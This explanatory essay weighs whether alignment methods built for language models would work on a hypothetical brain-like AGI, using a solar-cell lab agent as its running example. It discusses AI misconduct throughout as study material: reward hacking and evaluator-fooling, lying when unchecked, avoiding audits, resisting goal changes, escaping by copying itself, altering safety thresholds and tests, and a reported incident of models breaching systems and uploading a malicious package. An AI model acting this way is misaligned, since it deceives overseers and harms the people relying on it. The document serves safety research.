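# Which language-model alignment techniques would carry over to brain-like AGI

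## What brain-like AGI is and how it differs from a language model

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical system that would learn and plan by the same general algorithms as the human brain. Those algorithms let people develop language, science and industry without anyone to teach them. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system able to do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, including work that nobody has shown it how to do. The idea's main exponent is Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he says that he does not mean a copy of a particular person's brain, a simulation of spiking neurons, or a rerun of evolution on a computer. The system would not necessarily have human drives or goals.

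Alignment is the problem of giving an AI the motivations its designers intended. Most of the techniques AI companies now use for this were developed for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, which learn mainly by imitating human text. A brain-like AGI would acquire its abilities and goals differently. A technique that works on a language model might therefore depend on something that a brain-like AGI lacks, or might work at first but lose its effect as the AGI kept learning.

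Suppose a company puts a brain-like AGI in charge of a laboratory and asks it for better solar cells. The agent controls furnaces, robot arms and a test bench, reads the literature, orders supplies and deals with the staff. It works for years and learns throughout. Byrnes often uses solar cells as an example himself. *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), from his online series on the safety of brain-like AGI, includes a drive to invent a better solar cell among the motivations that programmers might try to build in.

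### The parts of the agent

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to use a form of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. "Model-based" means the agent also learns to predict the world and uses its predictions to plan. "Actor-critic" means one part of the agent proposes actions and another judges them.

The *world model* holds the agent's beliefs. It starts with random contents and improves by predicting what will happen next and adjusting when the prediction is wrong. After a year in the laboratory, it would contain patterns that correspond to humidity, the grain of a crystal, the supplier who ships late, and the technician who switches the agent off for maintenance. Nobody labels these patterns or decides where in the network they will form.

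The *planner* uses the world model to construct possible plans ("heat the film ten minutes longer", "order the purer solvent") and predict their likely results. The *value function* then scores each imagined plan. A plan that scores well is kept and begins to control what the agent does, while one that scores badly is replaced by another idea. For such an agent, to want something is to score it highly. *In highly contingent defense of interpretability in the loop* (Byrnes, 2026) suggests, as a toy model, thinking of desires as a linear function of beliefs. If *x* is the list of current activity levels in the world model and *w* is a list of learned weights, the value of the current thought is *w · x*. A thought of a record-breaking cell scores well because the patterns it activates have large positive weights.

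The designers write the *reward function* in ordinary code. It scores what is happening now. Its counterpart in people makes pain bad and makes food good when they are hungry. For the solar-cell agent, the reward function might be as simple as one point for each cell that beats the previous record on the test bench.

Byrnes places the world model and the planner mainly in the cortex, the value function in the striatum, and the reward function in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He counts the cortex and striatum among the more than 90 percent of the brain that learns from scratch within a lifetime, and thinks the genome lays down most of the circuitry of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Neuroscientists dispute this picture, and even a sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls it "far from validated in its details". Even if it is wrong about brains, somebody could still build a machine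 that works this way.

Programmers write the reward function before the world model has learned anything, so it cannot refer to the agent's concept of fraud or of a contented customer. Those concepts do not exist yet, and programmers cannot predict where in the model they will form. The genome has the same limitation. It can make a mouse run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird, but it cannot connect any reaction to "a colleague whose work I admire". Byrnes's proposed solution, as Asterisk explains it, is a set of perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned circuits called Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular innate signal, such as goosebumps or tears, from whatever thought is active. The value function is the assessor that predicts how good or bad things are overall.

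The designers choose what goes into the reward function, and little obliges them to include human-like drives. *Two subsystems* argues that a young agent probably needs some innate curiosity, or it will never learn enough to be useful. It does not seem to need sympathy, guilt or loyalty to learn. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual social instincts but understand the world perfectly well. He expects developers to include curiosity and whatever drive suits their purposes, such as increasing a company's bank balance. He expects them to add social instincts only if someone works out how these operate and persuades them to do so.

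### One learning step

The value function starts out as random as the world model, and rewards shape it. A standard rule for this, temporal-difference learning, rests on a single formula:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the agent was in, s′ is the one it has just reached, and r is the reward it received on the way. V is the value function's estimate of the reward still to come, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ (delta), is the error, which measures how much better or worse things turned out than the estimate V(s).

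Suppose the agent has just put a new film in the furnace, a situation it values at V(s) = 2. The finished cell earns a reward of r = 1 and gives the agent a promising sample to follow up, a situation it values at V(s′) = 3. With γ = 0.9, the error is δ = 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 1.7. Because the error is positive, the agent comes to value the earlier situation more. With a learning rate of 0.1, V(s) rises from 2 to 2.17, and if the same thing kept happening, it would approach 3.7, where the error is zero. Whatever usually comes before the furnace then gains value too, because it leads to a situation the agent now values more. Value spreads backwards in this way from the test bench to the furnace, to the choice of solvent, and to the habit of reading papers about solvents, so the agent ends up wanting many things that are not in its reward function.

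Some dopamine neurons fire in close parallel to errors of this kind, which is one reason to think that brains do something similar. However, credit can go to the wrong cause. In *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes gives the example of a person who is punched in the stomach by Tessa, mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, and is skittish around Jessa afterwards. Similarly, a solar-cell agent with a false theory of why a batch succeeded would come to want the wrong thing.

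### The nearest existing systems

MuZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. It learns a model that predicts how a game will go and uses it to search for good moves. Dreamer agents practise on outcomes predicted by a learned world model, and one learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any examples of human play. Byrnes thinks the safety problems of brain-like AGI would have more in common with MuZero's than with a language model's, although brain-like AGI would not be exactly like either.

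MuZero and Dreamer have most of the components of brain-like AGI but lack its range of abilities. Today's reinforcement learning does very well at chess or Pac-Man but badly in many other settings. People can cope with rare rewards in unsimplified environments, make plans that contain other plans, and sometimes carry out an entirely new plan correctly on the first attempt. Byrnes's examples are moon landings and palace coups. MuZero and Dreamer also learn in training runs that researchers set up around particular tasks, whereas Byrnes has in mind a system that accumulates knowledge in an open-ended way.

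Whether anyone will close the gap is uncertain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes treats the human cortex as proof that a far better learning algorithm exists, but concedes that nobody knows how the cortex works. The architecture has other advocates, and Asterisk notes that it overlaps considerably with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's proposals. But many researchers believe that sufficiently large language models need neither continual learning nor a separate world model. If they are right, studying the brain would contribute little to AI safety. Byrnes is confident that language models will never reach AGI, though he allows that he could be wrong.

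### Making a language model

Developers make a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, a neural network processes an enormous amount of text and at every point predicts the next token, a word or part of one. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. The system writes by picking a token from its predictions, adding it to the text and repeating.

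Post-training then adjusts the pretrained model. In *preference fine-tuning*, people or an AI judge compare the model's answers, and developers train it towards the preferred ones, often using a reward model, a second network that learns to score answers as the judges would. They commonly add a penalty that keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. Developers then use *reinforcement learning on checkable tasks*, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, a checker grades them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

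How much each stage contributes is a matter of dispute. Byrnes illustrates his view with figures that he admits are somewhat made up, for the chance that a model produces a correct proof of a difficult theorem:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After preference fine-tuning | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 30% |

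Going from the first figure to the last takes about 164 doublings, and pretraining accounts for 156 of them. Byrnes therefore claims that language models owe their abilities overwhelmingly to imitation. In the same table, the model fails 99 times in 100 until the last stage, so a developer could reasonably say that reinforcement learning made it useful. A commenter on Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) objects that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training and that findings from older models may not hold for long. Byrnes grants that his rule of thumb might fail if that share grows enough.

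This argument doesn't arise for the solar-cell agent, because its competence comes from reward. MuZero would never learn to prefer one move to another if its reward function always returned zero. A pretrained language model writes fluent prose without ever having received a reward. It picks up human habits of conduct along with the prose, which is the main reason imitation matters for alignment.

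### Where the beliefs and desires sit

A language model has no separate component for its goals. Its knowledge of solar cells and its tendency to answer honestly are stored in the same weights, and every stage of training changes those weights. When developers train it to give kinder answers, they may change its goals, its beliefs, or only its manner, and they cannot always tell which from the answers alone.

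A brain-like agent has a separate world model and value function, with surprising measurements changing the first and reward errors changing the second. The agent can therefore expect an experiment to fail while wanting it to succeed. Byrnes calls this separation a huge difference between brains and language models, and it matters for any technique that tries to alter a system's goals while leaving its knowledge intact. One of his commenters suggests imitating it in a language model by restricting certain updates to whichever parameters are responsible for desires, but adds that it isn't clear such parameters exist.

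The compartments are not fully separate. What the agent wants affects which experiments it runs and which papers it reads, and so eventually what it believes. Byrnes acknowledges such indirect routes and expects them to cause trouble. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* raises a more basic objection, arguing that human values form on principles not very different from those behind current deep learning. If that is right, experience with language models may be a better guide to a brain-like agent than its architecture suggests.

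### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

*Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The standard example is an agent trained to play the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The designers wanted it to race but rewarded it for points, so it learned to spin in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of following the course. The solar-cell agent could similarly shine a brighter lamp on its cells than the test bench assumes, making every cell look more efficient than it is.

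*Goal misgeneralization* means pursuing, in new situations, a goal that matched the reward only in the old ones. Byrnes contrasts a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose the laboratory's staff check every report in the agent's first year and penalize every false one. An agent that dislikes lying and an agent that dislikes getting caught will both behave well, so the record of rewards is equally consistent with either. They will behave differently when they think of a lie that nobody could check. An agent that hasn't yet carried out that plan has received no reward for it, so it has to rely on its value function, which has not been trained on such a case.

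Continual learning gives some protection here, because when the agent acts on a misjudged plan, the resulting reward corrects the value function for next time. Byrnes gives two exceptions in *Foom & Doom 2*. The correction comes too late for irreversible acts, such as editing the reward function or sending a copy of the agent out of the laboratory. It never comes for things the agent deliberately avoids trying, as a person may refuse an addictive drug so as not to start wanting it.

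Researchers who find either fault today switch the agent off, change the reward or the training environment, and start again. Byrnes expects this to work well until agents plan well enough to anticipate the change. The solar-cell agent would then see a technician about to rewrite its goals as another obstacle to better solar cells.

### Three questions for every technique

Language-model alignment techniques differ in what they act on. Some change the text the model learns from, some change its weights afterwards, and some change its internal activity while it runs. Others help people judge the model's work without changing the model.

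A brain-like AGI never learns to write by predicting human text, so an alignment technique that depends on that stage of training may not carry over. But it has a value function separate from its beliefs, which a language model lacks. A technique that has to be applied to a language model without knowing which part to change might therefore have a clearer target in a brain-like AGI.

*Does the effect survive strong optimization and continued learning?* Byrnes describes preference fine-tuning as a light adjustment, because it only has to make a pretrained model favour some of the things it already does over others. The solar-cell agent has to learn all of its behaviour from scratch using its reward function. It would spend years looking for ways to earn reward, including loopholes in the reward function. By its third year, it would be acting on beliefs and desires that nobody had tested in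 its first year.

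## Training in two stages, and an agent that never stops learning

Developers of language models pretrain a model on text, adjust it, test it, and then release it with its weights frozen. Most alignment techniques now in use rely on what this order provides. Pretraining produces a model that already behaves in recognizably human ways. Developers can use that model as a reference point and penalize departures from it in later training. When training ends, they have a finished version to test before release. Because the weights then stay fixed, customers get the same model that was tested.

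The solar-cell agent would have little of this. It starts with a random world model and a random value function, so there is no well-behaved early version to stay near. Its owners could copy it at any time and test the copy, but the original would keep learning during the tests. Freezing its weights would defeat the purpose, because the laboratory wants an agent that learns on the job.

### What an agent learns from watching people

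In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls pretraining a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior", because the model predicts what a person would write and then outputs that prediction as its own writing. Byrnes argues that brains don't work this way. Predicting a colleague's next word means expecting certain sounds, while saying the word means sending commands to one's own mouth, and no simple rule converts one into the other. People do copy each other, but only when they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, or avoid it because someone she despises does.

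An agent with no social drives would learn only facts from watching people. If it sees a technician honestly log a failed batch, it learns that technicians record failures and that the manager reads the log and took the news calmly. None of this makes it want to record its own failures, unless doing so leads to something it already wants. Reading the whole internet wouldn't change that, though it would teach the agent a great deal about honesty, including how people detect lies.

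Byrnes uses the same difference to explain why language models mostly seem decent. Human writing contains sincere kindness, bad temper, and some kindness that conceals a plot. Preference fine-tuning removes much of the bad temper, but it can't separate sincere kindness from the scheming kind because the two look alike to a judge. Their proportions therefore stay roughly as they were in human writing, where most kindness is sincere. The solar-cell agent doesn't inherit these proportions, and if it is pleasant to the staff, that is because being pleasant has led to reward. Byrnes allows one exception, an agent whose reward function makes following norms feel good in itself, but nobody yet knows how to write such a reward function.

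Models trained by imitation copy faults too. Byrnes's *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026) gives the example of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot of 2023, which had no reinforcement learning. It picked fights, showed jealousy and tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Byrnes still thinks imitation is the least frightening way to train a model. However, the resulting models are less capable, which is why companies added reinforcement learning.

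### How much of a language model is still imitation

A language model is a better guide to the solar-cell agent when more of its ability comes from reinforcement learning. Byrnes's figures for the difficult proof were only a guess, but in July 2026 he set out his evidence in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it has to generate a long attempt to get a single piece of feedback. He estimates that reinforcement learning could use half the computing and still convey only 0.01% of the information.

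He also points to the reasoning that models write out before they answer. A checker usually grades the answer and ignores the reasoning, so enough reinforcement learning should let the reasoning drift into strings of odd tokens. The reasoning has become strange in places but is still mostly readable. He also cites experiments by Yue and colleagues, in which models without reinforcement learning could generally solve the same problems as models with it, given up to a thousand or so tries.

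Liu and colleagues reported the opposite in 2025. They found that reinforcement learning let models solve problems that the original models never solved, however often they tried. Byrnes responds with a calculation. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and the original model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem about 36% of the time, even though it already knew every step before training. Byrnes concedes that he only skimmed Liu's paper, and that the experiments supporting his own view are out of date and didn't use the best models.

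Byrnes sums up the comparison by calling reinforcement learning the elephant in the room and imitation the Mount Everest in the room. Several readers objected to how he measures the two. One pointed out that some of the information in a model records which pastry a certain bakery is famous for, which has no bearing on alignment, while the model's goals and habits of reasoning might take up very little information and matter most. Byrnes agreed about the bakery but replied that a pretrained model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat already has something like a goal, which it got from human writing.

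Another reader asked why companies would use a fifth or more of their compute on such an inefficient method. Byrnes answered that the change is small but improves what companies care about most, and that the only way to get it with less compute is to copy a model that already has it. A third commenter listed several ways in which labs get more out of reinforcement learning than the simple theory allows. This commenter still thought that models get more from people than from their own discoveries, but by a much smaller margin than the comparison of a mountain to an elephant suggests.

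The objection about the bakery seems right. Counting information does not show how much reward has changed what a model is inclined to do, and neither side has a good way to measure that. But the objection gives no reason to worry less about the solar-cell agent. If a little reinforcement learning can reshape the goals of a model trained extensively on human writing, an agent that gets all its goals from reward has even less to constrain them. Byrnes draws a similar conclusion about language models. They already cheat in ways typical of reinforcement learning after what he considers a small amount of it, and the amount is growing.

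### Whether language models will learn on the job

Language models might also come to resemble the agent by learning after release. In March 2026, Byrnes argued in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that they can't pick up this ability by imitation. Suppose a network is trained to predict the moves of a program teaching itself an Atari game, from its first random moves to expert play, and is then frozen and left to play. To keep improving as the program did, it would have to reproduce, with fixed weights, the effect of millions of changes to another network's weights. Byrnes thinks no practical network could do this. In the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he says that a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not the learning in between.

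In the same discussion, Byrnes proposes a test that would seal millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then check whether they had invented new sciences, as people did. Something in that world would have to decide which new ideas to keep, and without some standard of success, errors would accumulate. He expects that standard to gradually replace the influence of pretraining. On this view, a language model that passed the test would have the same problem as the solar-cell agent. A commenter doubts that such invention requires anything so ruthless. The commenter argues that people who forgot everything after an hour but could write might still invent a great deal by taking obsessive notes, and that they would keep their social instincts.

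Most jobs demand far less than founding new sciences, and HunterJay (2026), in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, expects notes to be enough for them. If a model has a context window of a million tokens, needs half of it for its current task, and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each of ten tasks a day, it has room for 50 days of notes. By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the notes and compresses them. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gives this some support. In its experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked through 97 tasks four times with its weights frozen, while an external memory stored what it had learned from feedback. It solved 26 tasks on the first pass and 48 on the fourth. Without the memory, it didn't improve.

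Changing the weights may work better. In *CLaaS* (2026), Fallah, Naihin and colleagues compared agents that were trained while in use with agents that only kept their experience as text in their context. On the adversarial task they studied, the trained agents carried more over to later tasks and forgot less. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) describes designs that go further, such as Titans, a Google system with a memory module that adjusts its own weights whenever an input is unexpected. The largest Titans model he found had 760 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

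Which approach developers adopt matters a good deal for alignment. A model that learns through notes keeps the weights that its developers tested, and people can read the notes and delete the bad ones. We would therefore learn little from success with such models about aligning a brain-like agent, whose experience directly changes its world model and value function. Models that retrain themselves during deployment are a much closer comparison.

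### Testing something that keeps changing

*In-Cell Learning* (2026), a proposal for letting released models update themselves, identifies the main drawback of continual learning as "loss of certification". After release, a model accumulates benchmark results, security reviews and approvals, each of which applies to one exact set of weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* that a language model's safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so new learning can overwrite it. A brain-like agent's separate value function only partly prevents this, because rewards keep changing it.

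Safety training currently comes near the end of training, and no later training undoes it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) calls this the last-mover advantage. Auditors can then test the finished model in thousands of invented situations. Inventing several months of experience for an agent that keeps learning would be much harder, because each event would have to lead to the next. Auditors could instead test fresh copies of the agent at regular intervals, but this would be expensive. For the solar-cell agent, they would have to build a fake laboratory convincing enough to fool a system that has spent three years in the real one.

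Testing can fail even when the weights are fixed. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. Its audits before release had not revealed anything so severe, because nobody had tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When the company later built a simulated version, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two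 newer models about 30%.

Byrnes attributes these incidents to reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, which reward anything that satisfies the check. Anthropic's evidence neither confirms nor refutes this. The company looked for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Examples appeared in reinforcement learning transcripts but did not become more common as training went on. Reward can also improve behavior, since Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced the biased reasoning. The solar-cell agent's testers would face the same difficulty of imagining the right test, and they would have to keep devising new ones as the agent learned.

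### How values could drift, and how reward could correct them

An agent that learns on the job is trained on tasks that nobody has screened for bad lessons. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this with people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. Agents might also change their values by thinking about them. An agent that notices a conflict between helpfulness and honesty could rank one above the other or absorb both into a simpler principle, as some people move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. If many copies of an agent share a memory, one copy's new value could spread to the rest.

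Knoche is concerned with changes in concepts. A model may reliably refuse a certain kind of request until it learns to think of the request differently. Byrnes's toy formula for desires, *w · x*, illustrates the problem in a brain-like agent. Suppose the agent has learned to dislike deceiving the staff, so its pattern for deception has a large negative weight. In its second year it develops a new concept, "simplified reporting", which covers some of the same acts. The new pattern begins with whatever weight the learning algorithm gives it. If thinking of simplified reporting does not also activate the old pattern, the dislike of deception has no effect.

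Byrnes accepts that the agent changes in this way, and writes in *Foom & Doom 2* that even one with good intentions "becomes a different AGI as you run it". But he thinks language-model researchers worry too much about goals going wrong in unfamiliar situations, because they picture training as something that ends. If the solar-cell agent tries simplified reporting and loses reward for it, the new concept gets a negative weight that day, whereas a frozen model could repeat the mistake indefinitely.

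His two exceptions are irreversible acts and experiences that the agent deliberately avoids. He counts building another AGI as an irreversible act, and penalizing the first agent would not correct the second. Avoidance is harder to notice. An agent that has come to dislike audits might arrange its work so that none take place, and would then never receive the rewards that could have changed its mind. Avoidance could also protect a good value, if an agent that cared about the staff turned down work that might make it callous.

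Outside these exceptions, the result depends on the reward being right. Constant correction moves the agent's desires toward whatever the reward function scores highly, including behavior that exploits its loopholes. If the laboratory stops checking reports in the second year, continual learning will teach the agent that false reports don't lower its score, and any dislike of lying it learned in the first year may fade.

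### Whether alignment survives further training

Experiments on language models show that even harmless training can weaken alignment. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained several finished models on 60,000 samples of educational material about chemistry. Attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden answers succeeded about 2% of the time before this training and 20% to 60% of the time afterwards. Scores on tests of the models' values also fell. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original training brought the success rate back to about 2% and reversed most of the drop in values scores. Models that had learned their intended character from the start of pretraining still scored higher on values than the others, but they were no harder to trick.

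*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that the training examples that most damaged alignment were those that called for the largest changes to the weights, and that they pushed the model back towards its pretrained behaviour. Leaving them out preserved alignment without much loss on the new tasks, though the method needed 51% more computing. A laboratory could hardly use this filter on the solar-cell agent, since the results that call for the largest changes would often be the discoveries it was built to make. The agent also lacks the patterns from human writing that a language model falls back on when it loses its safety training.

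A more general approach is to make staying aligned part of the training objective. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, writes the quantity that training should minimize as

L = L_pref + λR − γM

L_pref measures how badly the model meets people's current preferences. R measures how far its behaviour has moved from earlier behaviour that people approved, and M is an optional term for keeping or retrieving records of past preferences. λ and γ are the weights on R and M. A high λ keeps the model close to the approved behaviour, but the model learns less. For a brain-like agent, the approved behaviour would be that of a younger and less competent version of itself, so Byrnes expects that any restraint strong enough to keep the agent safe would also stop it from becoming capable.

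Others would keep teaching good character for as long as the model learns. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a small amount of character training every day before the model resumes work. One researcher, in a debate with Byrnes, thought it more likely than not that initial and continuing character training would keep such models nice. He argued that people interpret new experiences through the values they already have, and that this often strengthens those values. A model could similarly check what it was about to learn against its existing character.

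Byrnes replied that character training depends on pretraining. It describes an honest assistant and relies on the model to continue in keeping with that description, because the model learned from human writing, where people who promise to be honest usually are. If everyone who made that promise in the training text had then lied, the same procedure would produce a model that lies. The further the weights move from pretraining, the less reason there is to expect the procedure to work. Developers could use a separate judge whose weights never change, but he expects a strong learner to find ways to fool it. He also expects a weak adjustment to be too small to correct a model that has drifted far.

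The chemistry experiment partly supports the optimists, because mixing a few old examples with many new ones restored most of what the models had lost. But those models went through only one modest round of training and could still draw on their pretraining. The laboratory could also replay old experiences to the solar-cell agent to keep it from forgetting what it had learned from them, but this would help only if the agent had learned the right lessons from the original rewards. Describing an honest assistant to the agent would not make it want to be one. The staff would need a reward that distinguished honest reports from merely convincing ones for as long as the agent kept learning.

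## Reward models learned from human comparisons

The laboratory could obtain a reward for honest reports by training a reward model on its staff's comparisons, as developers of language models do in preference fine-tuning. Nobody would then have to define honesty in code. The experiment that made the method practical, however, used agents that played video games and moved simulated robots.

### An experiment on reinforcement learners

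In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents for tasks where people can recognize good behaviour but can't easily demonstrate it or write a formula for it. Their agents started with random behaviour and had no human examples to copy. The Atari agents used an actor-critic algorithm, so they had a value function like the solar-cell agent's, but they had no learned world model to plan with.

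Three processes ran at the same time. As the agent acted, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more of the reward predicted by a reward model. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. The reward model trained on all the choices made so far, and the agent then learned from the updated version. The reward model averaged the scores of a small group of networks, and the person saw the pairs on which those networks disagreed most.

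On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, the results were mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. In the racing game Enduro, it beat a similar agent trained on the real score, because random exploration rarely leads to overtaking and people rewarded any progress towards it. People spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task and judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

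The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The robot practiced for about 70 hours of simulated time, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). A reward function that the researchers wrote by hand in two hours produced a clumsier backflip.

The announcement also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead fooled the evaluators by putting its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which let people judge depth. More comparisons without the lines would have made the problem worse, since each one would have trained the reward model to score the fake grasp more highly.

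### From choices to scores

The reward model gives each clip a score, r, and a standard formula turns two scores into a prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so even a vastly better clip wins only 95% of its comparisons.

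Developers of language models add a penalty. They train the model to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference, usually a frozen copy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's output probabilities have moved from π_ref's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The optimal model gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β).

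Suppose a gibberish response is a million times less likely than a sensible answer under the reference model. With β = 1, the gibberish needs about 13.8 more reward to become as likely as the answer, because e^13.8 is about a million. By the comparison formula, the reward model would have to predict that people would choose the gibberish a million times as often as the answer. With β = 0.1, an advantage of 1.38 would be enough.

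The solar-cell agent has no such reference when it starts, because its first version acts at random. If it chooses among ten actions a thousand times, every sequence has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, whether it ends in an honest experiment or a faked one, so the penalty treats the two alike.

### How quickly a reward model stops being a good guide

A reward model imperfectly copies human judgement, so at some point a higher score stops meaning better behaviour. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where that point lies. Human judges would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one.

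The true score rose at first and then fell. When the team picked the best of *n* answers, the true gain R fitted the curve R = d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/2b. Beyond d = a/b, the answers are worse than before any optimization. The team chose this curve using data up to the best of 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with the curve R = d(a − b·log d).

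Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the true score. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimize more than one with 1.2 billion, which counts against the assumption that a more capable system always exploits its reward model faster. Though popular, the penalty did not change the true score at a given divergence, so its effect was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

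Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they also suffer from overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the overoptimization curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgments used as a proxy for the true score.

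More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. They tested the effect of M with a judge of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels contained no errors, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best true score.

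Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √log M, and so the achievable improvement, by only 1.4. Doubling the improvement achievable from a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. The safe divergence also grows only with the logarithm of M, and a developer who allows more divergence than that risks rewarding answers the reward model has overrated. The theory assumes that the quality of each answer is unrelated to that of any other and that all the pairs are picked in advance. Both assumptions matter for agents. In the experiments, finished answers were selected or reweighted, and no new model was trained.

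### Does the method depend on gentle optimization?

Byrnes's first objection to using a reward model in brain-like AGI concerns this fragility. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he calls mild optimization "load-bearing" in preference fine-tuning. He agrees with an imaginary opponent that a language model optimized too hard against its reward model merely prints "bean bean bean", which harms nobody, because hard optimization damages the abilities it got from pretraining. The penalty preserves those abilities. But a brain-like agent needs hard optimization to become competent at all, so a flaw in its reward model would produce a competent agent with a strange goal.

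*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models this worry mathematically, using an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximizes a fixed reward for outcomes. Random behaviour is fairly safe in the model because serious harm takes skill. The paper's example is a coding agent that runs a power grid and earns reward for having few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator meant to test its code.

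The designers can avoid such results only by putting enough information into the reward. In simplified form, the theorem says

bits needed ≥ D/p

D measures the gap between acceptable results and those of an agent with an arbitrary goal. p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The outcome used is the one with the highest average chance. If an acceptable average result is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is best, and an arbitrary goal gives 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward must then contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about what the designers want. A comparison between two clips supplies at most one bit.

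That bound may be less severe in practice, because the theorem treats the value of each outcome as independent of the others, whereas people who have seen one faked result know something about the next. Marklund and colleagues also consider outcomes that fall into groups of equal value and argue that the requirement could remain just as large, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. They also prove that a reward with very little information can be useful if the agent starts from harmless behaviour and optimizes the reward only slightly. This agrees with Byrnes's view of language models.

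The 2017 agents are an awkward case for his argument. They had no reference model and gained all their abilities through optimization, yet they learned to walk and do backflips. Evidently, a reward model can train an agent from scratch. But those agents could not make long plans, and evaluators could see most of what mattered in a two-second clip. The solar-cell agent, by contrast, could understand which of its actions the staff never see.

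### "Do no harm" or "do not get caught"

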